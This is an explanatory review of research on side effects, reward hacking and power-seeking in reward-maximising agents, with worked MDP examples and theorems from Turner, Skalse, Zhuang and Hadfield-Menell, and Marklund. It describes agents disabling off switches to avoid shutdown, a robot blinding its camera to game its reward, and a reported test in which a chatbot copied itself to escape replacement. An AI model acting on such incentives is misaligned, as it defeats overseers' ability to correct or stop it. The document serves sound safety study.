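# Side effects and power-seeking that simple reward functions leave out

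## Background: what a reward function says and what it leaves out

Side effects and power-seeking are two kinds of unwanted behaviour in artificial agents that act to maximise a reward. A side effect is a change to the environment that the task did not require and the designer would not want, such as a robot breaking a vase as it crosses a room. Power-seeking is gaining or defending control that helps with almost any goal, such as control over resources, access or the agent's own off switch. Both can arise without malice or malfunction when the designer writes a reward that covers the task but leaves out nearly everything else, and the agent is very good at maximising it.

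### Rewards, policies and values

Most of the theory uses one model of sequential choice, the Markov decision process (MDP). An MDP consists of a set of states the world can be in, a set of actions, the probability of each next state for every state and action, a reward for each step, and a discount rate. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The discount rate, written γ, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks later rewards. For example, at γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives after n steps counts for 0.9ⁿ at the start.

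A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each state. The optimal value of a state is the expected total discounted reward from that state onwards if the agent acts as well as possible, and an optimal policy achieves that value from every state. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) use optimal policies as a formal stand-in for highly intelligent agents. This is an idealisation, since trained systems make mistakes, but it is useful here because if an optimal policy smashes the furniture, the fault must lie in the reward rather than in the agent's incompetence.

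Designers give an agent a proxy reward, a function that leaves out some of what they care about. The true reward is the function that would express everything they care about in the situation. Nobody has written down the true reward for a real office or computer network, but the concept lets us state precisely what went wrong, which is that a policy scored well on the proxy reward and badly on the true reward.

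### Why an omission amounts to indifference

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, describe a robot that has to move a box across a room with a vase of water in its path. If the only reward is for moving the box, the robot will probably knock the vase over. The designer can add a penalty for knocking over the vase, but the robot could also short out electrical sockets or damage the walls, and it may not be feasible to identify and penalise every possible disruption. Amodei and colleagues argue more generally that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment implicitly expresses indifference about the rest, so an agent optimising it might cause major disruption for "even a tiny advantage" in the task.

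"Indifference" has a stronger meaning here than in ordinary speech. A person who does not care about vases will still not usually break one to save two seconds, because manners, the owner's anger and the mess hold them back. An optimiser compares plans by a single number. If that number has no term for the vase, the smallest difference in what it does measure decides between a plan that breaks the vase and one that spares it, however bad the damage would be.

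An agent's indifference to its surroundings matters more if random changes to the world are bad more often than good. Amodei and colleagues expect this because people have already arranged much of their surroundings to suit themselves, so a disruption moves the world away from a state that may reflect human preferences. They also distinguish side effects from reward hacking, in which the agent finds an easy way to maximise the formal objective that defeats its purpose. For example, a cleaning robot hacks its reward if it switches off its own camera so that it sees no dirt. If it breaks a vase while actually cleaning the floor, the damage is a side effect that the reward doesn't measure.

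### The vase, the omelette and some arithmetic

Suppose a robot's proxy reward is 1 for reaching a goal and 0 otherwise, with a discount factor of γ = 0.9. One path takes 4 steps and breaks a vase at step 2. A detour takes 6 steps and breaks nothing. The short path is worth 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656 under the proxy and the detour 0.9⁶ ≈ 0.531, so the optimal policy takes the short path and breaks the vase.

If the true reward subtracts a penalty c when the vase breaks, two steps of discounting reduce that penalty to 0.81c, and the short path's true value is 0.656 − 0.81c. The detour is better when c exceeds about 0.154, roughly a sixth of the goal's value. Above that threshold, switching from the detour to the short path raises the proxy reward but lowers the true one. Researchers call such a pair of rewards hackable.

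The proxy-optimal policy is the same whether the vase is worth 0.2 or 2,000. The gain from breaking it never exceeds 0.125, while the loss has no upper limit. Making the agent more patient does not fix the problem. At γ = 0.99, the short path is worth 0.961 and the long path 0.941, so the optimal policy still takes the short one. The paths tie only when there is no discounting, and then either is optimal under the proxy.

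An agent that could never do anything irreversible would be unable to do some tasks. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a second example alongside the vase, an agent whose task is to make an omelette. Broken eggs are as irreversible as a broken vase, so a ban on irreversible change would prevent the omelette however high the reward for it. But the agent has to break eggs to make an omelette, whereas the robot can reach its goal without breaking the vase if it takes some extra time. Krakovna drew the same distinction on the podcast AXRP, where she defined a side effect as an impact on the environment that is unnecessary for achieving the objective.

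An unnecessary change can still be harmless or welcome, so necessity alone does not quite settle which side effects an agent should avoid. Amodei and colleagues observe that if everyone likes a side effect, there is no need to avoid it. A general remedy therefore has to discourage breaking the vase and permit breaking the eggs, without requiring a list of every object in the building. Impact measures attempt this by penalising changes to the environment or to the agent's abilities in it.

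### Control as a means to almost anything

The robot breaks the vase because the reward function has no term for it. If the reward included a large enough penalty for breaking the vase, the robot would walk around it. Power-seeking has a different cause, which a modified version of the same room illustrates.

Suppose the room has an off switch. A person will press it with probability p before the robot reaches its goal, which ends the task with no reward, but the robot can first spend one extra step disabling the switch. A goal n steps away with a reward of 1 is worth (1 − p)γⁿ if the robot leaves the switch alone and γⁿ⁺¹ if it disables it. Disabling the switch is therefore better for the robot whenever p is greater than 1 − γ, which at γ = 0.9 means a chance of shutdown above 10%. This threshold doesn't depend on the distance to the goal or the size of the reward, so it is the same whether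 the goal is a box, a clean floor or a cup of coffee.

In the widest sense of "true reward", the switch is also a missing term, because the designer wants it to keep working and forgot to mention it. But the robot had an incentive to break the vase only because the vase happened to stand on the shortest path, and moving it a metre would remove that incentive. The incentive to disable the switch comes from the layout of the environment, in which every later reward depends on the robot still running. That incentive can remain even if the reward function assigns the correct value to every vase, wall and socket.

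In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), Stephen Omohundro argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will show certain "drives", tendencies that will be present unless designers explicitly counteract them. These include protecting themselves and acquiring resources. In the *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), based on the paper, he gave the example of a chess robot. A robot that is turned off plays no more chess, so its utility function ranks shutdown very low, and the robot will act to prevent it. It will also try to get space, time, matter and free energy, because these help with almost all goals.

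The argument assumes an agent whose model of the world includes its own shutdown and whose actions can change the probability of it. An ordinary chess program doesn't meet this condition, because it searches only over board positions. In MDP terms, its states include no "off" state and its actions cannot affect one, so the argument doesn't apply to it. Omohundro restricted his claim to sufficiently powerful systems, which presumably covers this condition, but his chess robot example makes it easy to overlook.

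Nick Bostrom gave the idea its usual name and a more careful statement in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His instrumental convergence thesis is that some means would raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists self-preservation, protecting one's present goals from alteration, better cognition, better technology and resources. These are instrumental values, wanted for the sake of something else, and Bostrom says that an artificial agent need not value its own survival for its own sake.

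He adds that the case for self-preservation assumes a goal that extends some way into the future, and that an agent may not benefit from acquiring resources if they are hard to get or if it lacks the technology to use them. But a modest goal gives less protection than one would expect. An agent with the goal of making 32 paperclips could, after making them, keep using resources to check the count again and again. Each check helps less than the one before, but if using resources has no downside for the agent and no alternative scores higher, it has no reason to stop.

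### The objection that this reads human drives into machines

Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun's 2019 Scientific American article, *Don't Fear the Terminator*, gives one objection to describing AI systems as having "drives". They argued that intelligence supplies the means to reach goals, not the goals themselves. In their view, humans associate intelligence with dominance because both helped a violent, social primate reproduce. Orangutans are also intelligent, but they live largely solitary lives and the females do not seek dominance. Zador and LeCun argued that AI systems never went through natural selection, so they had no need to evolve a survival instinct and can serve whatever goals people set for them.

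This argument is a sound reply to science fiction but not to Bostrom, who agrees with its main premise. His paper opens by warning against attributing human motives to machines, and he criticised Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests such motives. Most people fill out their tax returns to avoid trouble, not because they have a drive to do so. Similarly, the robot with the off switch has a reward, a discount rate and a 10% threshold, but no instinct.

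In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?* (2026), Geoffrey Hinton restates the old argument that any sufficiently intelligent agent that can form subgoals will realise it has to survive to achieve the goals people gave it. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, replies that human intelligence does not work this way, since a person asked for a cup of coffee does not first start accumulating all the world's resources. This is a good objection to the claim that intelligence as such leads to power-seeking. It is a weaker objection to the claim about simple rewards, because the person fetching coffee also cares about many other things and is not maximising anything very hard. Whether trained systems resemble that person or the optimiser in the MDP is an empirical question.

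The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo goes further, arguing that a system would need something like a precarious, self-maintaining body before it could care about its own existence. Survival would then be its core concern, not a subgoal. He may be right about what caring requires, but a policy can disable a switch even if nothing in the machine cares, and Mitchell grants that systems with access to a bank account could do catastrophic harm "even if they're just role-playing".

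### What different kinds of evidence can establish

A proof about MDPs covers every environment and reward that meets its premises, which no experiment can do. But such proofs are usually about optimal policies or idealised sets of policies. Turner and colleagues prove that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep options open. They define a quantity, POWER, that measures this ability to achieve many goals. They don't claim to show when large-scale power-seeking could become plausible, and they leave extending their results from optimal to learned policies to future work.

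Experiments with small agents address part of that gap. They usually take place in a gridworld, a board of a few squares on which the agent moves one square at a time. Krakovna and colleagues call their own gridworlds simplistic and claim only a proof of concept. Krakovna said on the AXRP podcast that gridworlds are useful because they are small enough for a researcher to know beforehand what the sensible behaviour is and check whether a method produces it, although they sometimes fail to capture the concept they were built to test. Failure in a gridworld is strong evidence against a method, while success shows that the method can work but not how well it would do in a world with too many states to list.

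Language-model agents, which act through tools such as a browser, a terminal or an email account, are much closer to what companies deploy, but the instructions they are given can make tests of them hard to interpret. Quanta Magazine reviewed the transcripts behind a popular story about a chatbot that copied itself to another server to escape replacement. It found that the testers, from Apollo Research, had told the chatbot to achieve its goal at all cost and that nothing else mattered. That instruction is close to a reward function with a single term, so the test is evidence about what simple objectives lead to. It is much weaker evidence about how a model behaves when given an ordinary task and instructions.

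Incidents involving real systems avoid the problem of contrived set-ups but have a worse one, because nobody can rerun the same events with a different reward or tighter permissions for comparison. An incident report can establish that damage occurred, and often how, but it usually can't settle whether the cause was an omission in the objective, a careless instruction or a plain error.

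## Proofs about rewards that omit something the designer values

The robot that breaks the vase is one example of proxy reward rising while true reward falls. Researchers have since proved results about whole classes of rewards and environments. Some results show only that this can happen, while others give conditions under which the loss of true reward becomes large.

### Hackable pairs and simplifications

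*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines when a pair of reward functions is hackable. If J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the expected total rewards that a policy π earns under the two functions, the pair is hackable when there are policies π and π′ with J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′). Otherwise the pair is unhackable, so if one function is a proxy and the other is the true reward, no improvement on the proxy can lower the true reward. The definition depends on the environment and on the set of policies considered, and most of the paper's results depend on that set.

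This definition compares only the two totals, so it covers both a robot that switches off its camera and a robot that breaks a vase. Amodei and colleagues classed the first as reward hacking and the second as a side effect.

An unhackable proxy may rank two policies equally where the true reward separates them, or separate two that the true reward ranks equally. Skalse and colleagues also define a stricter relation called simplification. A proxy simplifies the true reward if it never reverses the true ranking, keeps every tie in it and adds at least one new tie. A reward that gives every policy the same value meets this definition without distinguishing between any policies, and they call such a reward trivial.

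The main example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen. A policy is a choice of which rooms to clean, so there are eight policies, and each policy's total is the sum of the rewards for the rooms it cleans. Suppose the true reward is [1, 1, 1], one point per room, but the designer forgets the kitchen, so the proxy is [1, 1, 0]. This omission is safe because switching to a policy with a higher proxy total gains at least one point from the attic and bedroom and loses at most one from the kitchen, so the true total cannot fall.

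If the designer rewards only cleaning the attic, with a proxy of [1, 0, 0], the pair of true and proxy rewards becomes hackable. A robot that switches from cleaning the bedroom and kitchen to cleaning only the attic raises the proxy total from 0 to 1 but lowers the true total from 2 to 1.

The safe proxy [1, 1, 0] is not a simplification, because the true reward ranks the attic and the kitchen equally and the proxy does not. Ignoring small differences between rooms can produce a simplification. With true rewards of [1, 1.5, 2], for example, the proxy [1, 1, 1] creates new ties but never reverses the order. If the kitchen's true reward were 3, cleaning it alone would be worth more than cleaning the attic and bedroom, which would be worth 2.5 together, but the proxy would still rank the two rooms above the one. Skalse and colleagues suggest, as a rule of thumb, that a designer can leave out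 details that together matter less than any one of the details that remain.

### Why randomised policies spoil the safe cases

The proxy [1, 1, 0] is unhackable only if the robot can't choose at random whether to clean a room. Suppose it can, and one policy always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time, which earns 0.5 on the proxy and 1.5 on the true reward. Another policy never cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic 60% of the time, which earns 0.6 on both. Switching from the first policy to the second raises the proxy reward and lowers the true reward, so the proxy is hackable when random choices are allowed.

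Skalse and colleagues prove that the same thing happens in every MDP with finitely many states and actions. Over the set of all stochastic policies, which may choose actions at random, a pair of rewards is unhackable in only two cases: the rewards are equivalent, meaning they rank all policies identically, or at least one of them is trivial.

Equivalent rewards can differ by more than scale. For example, a designer can assign a number Φ(s) to each state s and add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for every move from s to s′. Over a whole run, the additions cancel except for a term that depends only on the starting state, so every policy's total shifts by the same amount. But a proxy will usually rank some policies differently from the true reward if it ignores something that the designer values and the agent can affect.

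The proof relies on the fact that a policy's expected total reward is linear in its visit counts. A policy's visit count for a state and action is the expected number of times it takes that action in that state, with later visits discounted. Its expected total reward is the sum, over all states and actions, of the reward multiplied by the visit count. Each policy can therefore be treated as a point whose coordinates are its visit counts, and each reward function as a set of fixed weights on those coordinates. Points with equal totals under one reward function lie on a flat surface, just as points of equal height on an evenly sloping hillside lie on a straight line.

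If the contours of two rewards aren't parallel, they cross at every point, and moving in some direction raises one reward and lowers the other. In the cleaning example, this means cleaning the attic a little more and the kitchen a lot less. Because the slopes are the same everywhere, this direction is also the same everywhere, so any set of policies that fills some volume in this space contains two policies that differ along it. Parallel contours avoid the problem only if both rewards rise in the same direction, which makes them equivalent.

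The problem remains even if the agent only ever uses policies that score well on the proxy, because those policies also fill a volume. A robot that always cleans the bedroom and kitchen, and cleans the attic 99% of the time, earns 1.99 on the proxy [1, 1, 0] and 2.99 on the true reward. A robot that always cleans the attic and bedroom but never the kitchen earns 2 on both, which is 0.01 more proxy reward and 0.99 less true reward than the first robot earns.

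The theorem doesn't apply to a finite set of policies, because such a set has no volume. Skalse and colleagues prove that for any true reward, and any finite set containing two policies with different visit counts, there is a non-trivial proxy that is unhackable but not equivalent to the true reward. The proof gradually turns the true reward into its opposite. Along the way, some two policies must switch order, and before they do, they must have equal value. The reward at the first such tie is the proxy.

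Simplifications are harder to find. One always exists if all the policies have different true values, but ties in the true reward can rule it out. In the cleaning example with true reward [1, 1, 1], a proxy that adds up room values and preserves the ties must value all three rooms equally, so it is either equivalent to the true reward or trivial. Even where a safe proxy exists, a designer may naturally write down an unsafe one, such as [1, 0, 0].

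Unhackability is a very strict condition, so failing it is weak evidence of danger. The proxy [1, 1, 0.999] fails it too, although no improvement on that proxy can lower the true reward by more than 0.001. The definition also treats the two rewards symmetrically, so it counts policies with low proxy reward and high true reward that would probably never come up in training. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a robot that solves climate change while learning to wash dishes. They stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". They suggest counting only losses above some threshold, or weighting pairs of policies by how likely they are to come up in training.

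The theorem implies that if the true reward expresses broad human values and the proxy describes a narrow task, the pair is hackable, so a designer can't call the proxy safe under every possible course of optimisation. Whether a particular course of training finds a change that raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward has to be tested. In experiments by Alexander Pan and colleagues that the paper cites, training on hand-made proxies led to reward hacking in five of nine settings.

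### Omitted attributes that compete for resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) uses a model that gives more information about the size of the loss. A state of the world is a list of L attributes, and the designer's utility U rises with every one of them. The proxy utility rises with only J < L of them and does not depend on the rest. A constraint C(s) ≤ 0 determines which states are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses up some shared resource. Each attribute has a lower bound. The agent changes the state continuously and eventually makes proxy utility as high as possible.

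The first theorem is that if this process settles at some state, every omitted attribute is at its lower bound there. If an omitted attribute were above its bound, the agent could lower it slightly and spend the freed resource on an attribute in the proxy. Proxy utility would rise, so the process could not have settled.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content. The designer cares about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. Utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares can't exceed 100, a limit that represents users' finite attention and limited screen space. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement quality, partly because community well-being is extremely hard to measure.

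For example, suppose every lower bound is zero, revenue and engagement both start at 1, and diversity and well-being both start at 7. The agent then shifts resources evenly from diversity and well-being to revenue and engagement.

| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy utility | True utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
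| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

Optimisation helps at first, because the system had neglected revenue and engagement. True utility falls after the midpoint, and the final step raises proxy utility by 0.14 but lowers true utility by 1.86.

Under the first theorem, true utility can still end higher than it started. If all four attributes had started at 1, it would have risen from 4 to 14.14, even though diversity and well-being ended at zero. A second theorem gives conditions under which a loss is certain. Roughly, pushing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable. Formally, for every level u, the set of possible states with utility of at least u must be compact, meaning closed and bounded. Then, for any chosen level, true utility ends up below it if the lower bound of at least one omitted attribute is low enough, whichever attributes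 the proxy contains.

A smaller example shows why both conditions matter. It has two attributes, x and y, with x + y ≤ 0, and utility is −e⁻ˣ − e⁻ʸ, so each further drop in either attribute lowers utility by more. The world starts at x = y = 0 with a utility of −2, and the proxy contains only x. If y can't fall below −2, the agent ends at a utility of about −7.5. If y can fall to −5, utility ends at about −148, and lowering the bound further reduces utility without limit. But if utility were x + y, the agent would trade y for x one for one, and the designer would lose nothing.

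The proof relies heavily on the assumption that all attributes compete for a shared resource. This is reasonable for a screen with limited space or a department with a fixed budget. It fails if changing an omitted attribute frees no resources, as with the colour of the walls the robot passes. It can also fail if the attribute supports the proxy. If unhappy users leave the site and advertising revenue falls, the agent has some reason to keep them happy. The vase is an intermediate case, since breaking it saves two steps, but only once.

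Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell then analyse three remedies. The simplest is to have the agent keep all omitted attributes at their starting values. If the proxy matches true utility when the omitted attributes have those values, every gain in proxy utility is an equal gain in true utility. Impact measures are meant to approximate this without a list of the attributes, which Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell acknowledge is difficult when the set is large and unknown.

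The second remedy lets the human replace the proxy at regular intervals or switch the agent off. This alone cannot guarantee a gain in true utility, because in the worst case the agent destroys a great deal of an omitted attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. The best guaranteed result is therefore zero, which the human gets by switching the agent off immediately. The human can do better if the agent is efficient, meaning that it lowers omitted attributes only as far as this benefits the proxy. The human can then build the proxy from the attributes that currently add the most utility per unit of resource, a ratio the paper calls sensitivity, and small enough steps will raise true utility.

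In the recommender example, revenue and engagement start with a sensitivity of 0.5, compared with about 0.07 for diversity and well-being, so the original proxy is the right one to begin with. All four sensitivities reach 0.1 when every attribute equals 5, and the human should stop the agent there. The third remedy combines the other two. In each round, the proxy contains only the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the agent holds the others constant. This process converges to the best possible state.

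The interactive remedies need a human who knows how much each attribute currently matters, including the well-being the designers left out because they couldn't measure it. The agent must also change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not interfere with their ability to change the proxy. An agent that gains by disabling its off switch would violate that last condition.

### Rewarding a means as if it were an end

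Designers often add rewards for progress towards a goal, and people who judge an agent's behaviour tend to do the same. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly this can go in an environment with three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, which gives no reward. If it chooses "move" there, it has a small probability ε of reaching the instrumental state, where each step gives a reward of −1. From the instrumental state it can stay put indefinitely or move on to the terminal goal, which gives a large reward M and leads back to the common state.

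The best policy always moves, and its average reward per step is ε(M − 1)/(1 + 2ε). With M = 100 and ε = 0.01, this is about 0.97. Suppose that, to encourage the agent to visit the instrumental state, the proxy gives that state +1 (1% of the reward for the goal) instead of −1. An agent that stays there then earns 1 per step on the proxy. An agent that keeps moving earns about 0.99, because after each visit to the goal it spends about 100 steps in the common state. The optimal policy for the proxy is therefore to stay, and its true average reward is −1, the lowest possible in this environment. The critical reward for the instrumental state, above which staying is optimal, is εM/(1 + ε), here about 0.99.

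The general theorem concerns proxies that conflate reward with value. Up to scale and a constant, such a proxy mixes (1 − β) parts true reward with β parts optimal value, so it partly rewards being in a promising position. Marklund and colleagues prove that for any minimum β, however small, the proxy's optimal policy earns −1 once the goal reward M is large enough and the chance ε of moving on is small enough. A smaller β requires a larger M and a smaller ε for the same result. The proof uses ε < β/3 and M > 9/β², so for a β of 10%, a goal reward above 900 and a 3% chance of moving on are sufficient.

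This kind of error can arise when a system learns its reward from human choices. A person comparing two short clips of behaviour may prefer the one that ends in a better position, but a common learning method assumes the choice reflects only the rewards inside the clip. Marklund and colleagues prove that, in this case, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant if there are unlimited comparisons of single steps and they connect all the states. In the three-state environment, this leads to the worst outcome whenever M is above (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is only slightly more than 1 when ε is small.

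These theorems about bad outcomes cover only the three-state environment. Marklund and colleagues expect the same problem wherever an agent can't often revisit highly rewarding states but can easily revisit promising ones that give little reward. They point to an agent trained with a learned reward on the video game Montezuma's Revenge, which stayed on the top rung of a ladder indefinitely instead of going on to fetch a key.

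They also describe a perverse case in which the designer wants the agent to shut down. If the proxy rewards steps towards shutdown, the agent may have an incentive to stay on and keep collecting those rewards. This incentive comes from a flaw in the reward function, whereas the instrumental argument of Omohundro and Bostrom applies even when the reward function doesn't reward such steps.

### How much information a safe objective needs

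Skalse and colleagues observed in 2022 that nobody had rigorously established the claim that power-seeking makes even slight errors in a reward potentially catastrophic. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) study catastrophe without relying on power-seeking. They ask how much information about the true reward a proxy must contain before a highly capable agent can safely maximise it.

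Rewards in the model are "consequentialist", meaning that they depend only on outcomes and not on how the agent brings them about. The designer first fixes a proxy reward. The agent then learns everything about the environment and picks the policy with the highest expected proxy reward.

They compare the result with two baselines. V₀ is the best true value of a policy chosen with no knowledge of the environment or the reward. For example, a robot with an untrained network for a policy would probably fall over and lie there, which is useless but harmless. V̄ is the best true value from a fully capable agent that maximises a reward unrelated to the true one. They expect V̄ to be far lower than V₀, because such an agent would rearrange the world to suit an arbitrary objective. They call performance catastrophic if it falls below a threshold V† between V̄ and V₀.

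If the proxy keeps the agent's expected true reward at V† or above, the theorem gives a lower bound on the information it contains:

I(r\*; r̂) ≥ (1/p) × D(V† ‖ V̄ + σ̄/2)

The left side is the mutual information between the true reward r\* and the proxy r̂, which is a lower bound on the number of bits the designer has to supply. On the right, σ̄ is the standard deviation of the true reward behind V̄. D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how different two probability distributions are, here those of two biased coins with the given chances of heads. It grows as safe outcomes become rarer. p is the highest probability with which a capable agent could bring about any single chosen outcome, averaged over environments. If p is small, the agent often can't reach a given safe outcome, so the proxy has to identify many alternatives.

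Suppose that V† is 0.5, V̄ + σ̄/2 is 0.001 and p is one in a million. D is then about 4 bits, and the bound is about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which a designer could easily supply. Marklund and colleagues reach a prohibitive amount by assuming that each outcome is a long record of observations that might take terabytes to specify, and that the designer needs millions or billions of such records. For D to reach even one terabyte at the same threshold, V̄ + σ̄/2 would have to be smaller than 2 to the power of minus ten trillion. That may be true of raw streams of data, most of which describe no recognisable world, but it is an assumption about the environment that the theorem doesn't establish.

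The theorem also assumes that the true reward is independent of which outcomes are attainable, and that the rewards of different outcomes are independent of each other. Under the second assumption, knowing that one outcome is good gives no information about an almost identical one, yet learned rewards are useful because they generalise. A second theorem relaxes this assumption by sorting outcomes into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same reward, and the rewards of different groups are independent. In this version, p is the probability of reaching the most attainable group.

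Marklund and colleagues argue that grouping barely helps, because similar outcomes are likely to be attainable or unattainable together. But a single group that is attainable in almost every environment would bring 1/p close to 1, and "the agent switches itself off and changes nothing" is plausibly such a group. An agent that always chose it would be safe but useless, so the harder question is how much information a designer needs for an agent that is both safe and useful.

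### Stopping before the optimum

In both worked examples with a peak in true reward, the last small gain in proxy reward comes with a large loss of true reward. The recommender loses 1.86 of true utility, about a third of its total fall from the peak, while gaining the final 1% of proxy utility. In the three-state environment with M = 100 and ε = 0.01, a policy that picks its actions at random earns about 0.50 per step in proxy reward and 0.48 in true reward. The policy that always moves earns 0.99 and 0.97, and the policy that stays in the instrumental state earns 1 and −1. An agent in this environment that stopped at 99% of the best proxy score could therefore have an almost ideal policy. But training could go directly from random behaviour to staying in the instrumental state, without passing through that policy.

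Skalse and colleagues' theorem does not identify a score at which it is safe to stop optimising, because hackable pairs remain among near-optimal policies. They conclude that preventing reward hacking requires restricting the set of policies or controlling the optimisation, but proving that a hackable pair exists does not establish how much optimisation is acceptable. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a stopping rule based on when sensitivities become equal, but it assumes an efficient agent and a human who can measure those sensitivities.

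The 2026 paper by Marklund and colleagues includes a positive result called "Goldilocks' Law". It adds a penalty for moving away from the best uninformed policies, and λ sets the strength of optimisation relative to that penalty. If some of those policies turn out better than others, then for any positive information budget there is a proxy and a λ above zero for which the agent does better than V₀.

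The proof constructs a particular proxy by adding independent random noise to a scaled-down copy of the true reward. Mild optimisation of this proxy helps because the noise has no systematic direction. A reward that omits the vase is wrong in the same direction every time, so the proof does not show that mild optimisation of such a reward helps. The proof also gives no method for choosing λ when the proxy is already fixed.

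Developers already limit optimisation by stopping training early or keeping a language model close to its original version, but Marklund and colleagues note that this also limits what the system can achieve. They suggest updating the proxy during operation as a possible alternative. The catastrophe theorem does not cover the many systems that stop learning before deployment and do not explicitly maximise any reward afterwards, and Marklund and colleagues leave open under what conditions these systems are safe.

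## Theorems on power-seeking in Markov decision processes

The proofs about proxy rewards compare two reward functions in one environment. Turner and colleagues keep the environment fixed, vary the reward function and ask what the optimal policies have in common. They show that Omohundro and Bostrom's claim holds in an MDP under conditions that concern only the layout of the environment.

Power here means the ability to achieve many different goals. In an MDP, a goal is a reward function, so an agent's power in a state should depend on how well it could do from there under many reward functions.

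### Power as average optimal value

The paper's running example is a graph with eight states. From the start, the agent can go left, go right or enter a dead end, where it stays for good. Going left leads to a junction and then to two further states, here called L1 and L2. The agent can stay in L1 indefinitely, but from L2 it has to go back to L1. Going right leads to another junction and two states, R1 and R2, which have the same connections except that the agent can stay in R2 as well. Once the agent leaves the start, it can never return.

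Suppose each state has its own random reward, independent of the others and uniform between 0 and 1. The agent knows these rewards and acts optimally. POWER, which Turner and colleagues write in capitals to separate it from the everyday notion, measures how well the agent does on average:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

V\*(s, γ) is the optimal value of state s, R(s) is the reward in s, and E is the average over reward functions. The formula subtracts R(s) because the agent collects that reward whatever it does next, and a reward the agent can't influence shouldn't count toward the state's power.

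The fraction in front makes values comparable across discount rates. The discounted weights of the remaining rewards add up to γ/(1 − γ), which grows without limit as γ approaches 1. Multiplying by the fraction divides the total by this sum, giving a weighted average reward per step that lies between 0 and 1 if the rewards do.

In the dead end, every future step brings the same reward, whose expected value is 1/2. At R1, the agent can stay or move to R2 and stay there, so it picks the better of two rewards. The larger of two uniform random numbers averages 2/3, which is the POWER of R1 at every discount rate. L1 falls in between because, if L2 has the higher reward, the agent can alternate between L1 and L2 but spends only half its time in the better state. For a very patient agent, the POWER of L1 is 7/12, or about 0.58.

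The best of n independent uniform rewards averages n/(n + 1), so each extra option adds less POWER than the one before. Delay also reduces POWER. Suppose an agent must pass through one state before it can choose among three resting states (states where it can stay forever). Its POWER is (1 − γ)/2 + 3γ/4, compared with 2/3 for an agent that can choose between two resting states immediately. The delayed choice gives more POWER only if γ is above 2/3. *Seeking Power is Often Convergently Instrumental in MDPs*, an informal guide to an earlier version of the paper, describes two roommates who agree that one will choose today's ice cream shop and the other will choose where they live next year. The first gains short-term POWER and the second gains long-term POWER.

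POWER also assumes that the agent always finds the optimal policy, which can give odd results. Turner and colleagues note that some policy has a person pick the winning lottery ticket, but it seems wrong to say that the person has the power to win. They describe an environment where one branch leads to two easily reached resting states and the other leads to three, two of which each require finding one exact action among an astronomical number. The second branch has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), although an agent that can't find the two special actions is better off with the first. Turner and colleagues therefore define a variant that averages over the policies the agent would actually use.

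### Comparison with empowerment

An older measure, empowerment, doesn't use reward functions. Christoph Salge and colleagues define it as the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and what it observes n steps later. In a deterministic world with finitely many states, this is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach in n steps. Empowerment is 0 bits in the dead end, where the agent can reach one such state, and 1 bit at R1, where it can reach two.

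Turner and colleagues object that the choice of n is arbitrary. In one of their graphs, empowerment depends on whether n is even or odd, so it doesn't converge as n grows. They also object that empowerment counts where the agent can be at a single moment and ignores how much control the agent has along the way. For example, from either L1 or R1, the agent can be in one of two places after any number of steps, so both states have an empowerment of one bit. But an agent at R1 can stay in whichever of its two states is better, which an agent at L1 can't always do, and POWER reflects this difference.

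Turner and colleagues acknowledge that one could adjust empowerment to handle such cases, perhaps by measuring control over whole trajectories. Empowerment also has the advantage that it doesn't require a distribution of reward functions, whereas the value of POWER depends on which distribution is chosen.

### What "most reward functions" means

The POWER values of 1/2, 7/12 and 2/3 hold for independent uniform rewards, and other distributions can reverse the ranking. If the only possible reward function gives 1 at L1 and L2 and 0 elsewhere, POWER is 1 at L1 and 0 at R1. Turner and colleagues count reward functions in groups to make claims that don't depend on one distribution.

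A permutation of a reward function keeps the same list of rewards but assigns them to different states. The orbit of a reward function is the set of all its permutations. To compare going left with going right, Turner and colleagues count the reward functions in each orbit for which right is optimal and left is not, and those for which left is optimal and right is not. Right is at least as good as left for "most" reward functions if the first count is at least as large as the second in every orbit. Turner and colleagues apply the same definition to distributions of reward functions to compare the POWER of two states.

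For example, a reward function that gives 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else has an orbit of eight members, one for each state. Going right is optimal for the three members with the reward at the right junction, at R1, or at R2. Going left is optimal for the three with the reward at the left junction, at L1, or at L2. Neither direction is better for the other two. If the reward is 1 in two states, the orbit has 28 members. At γ = 0.9, going right is better for 10 of them, going left is better for 8, and neither is better for the remaining 10.

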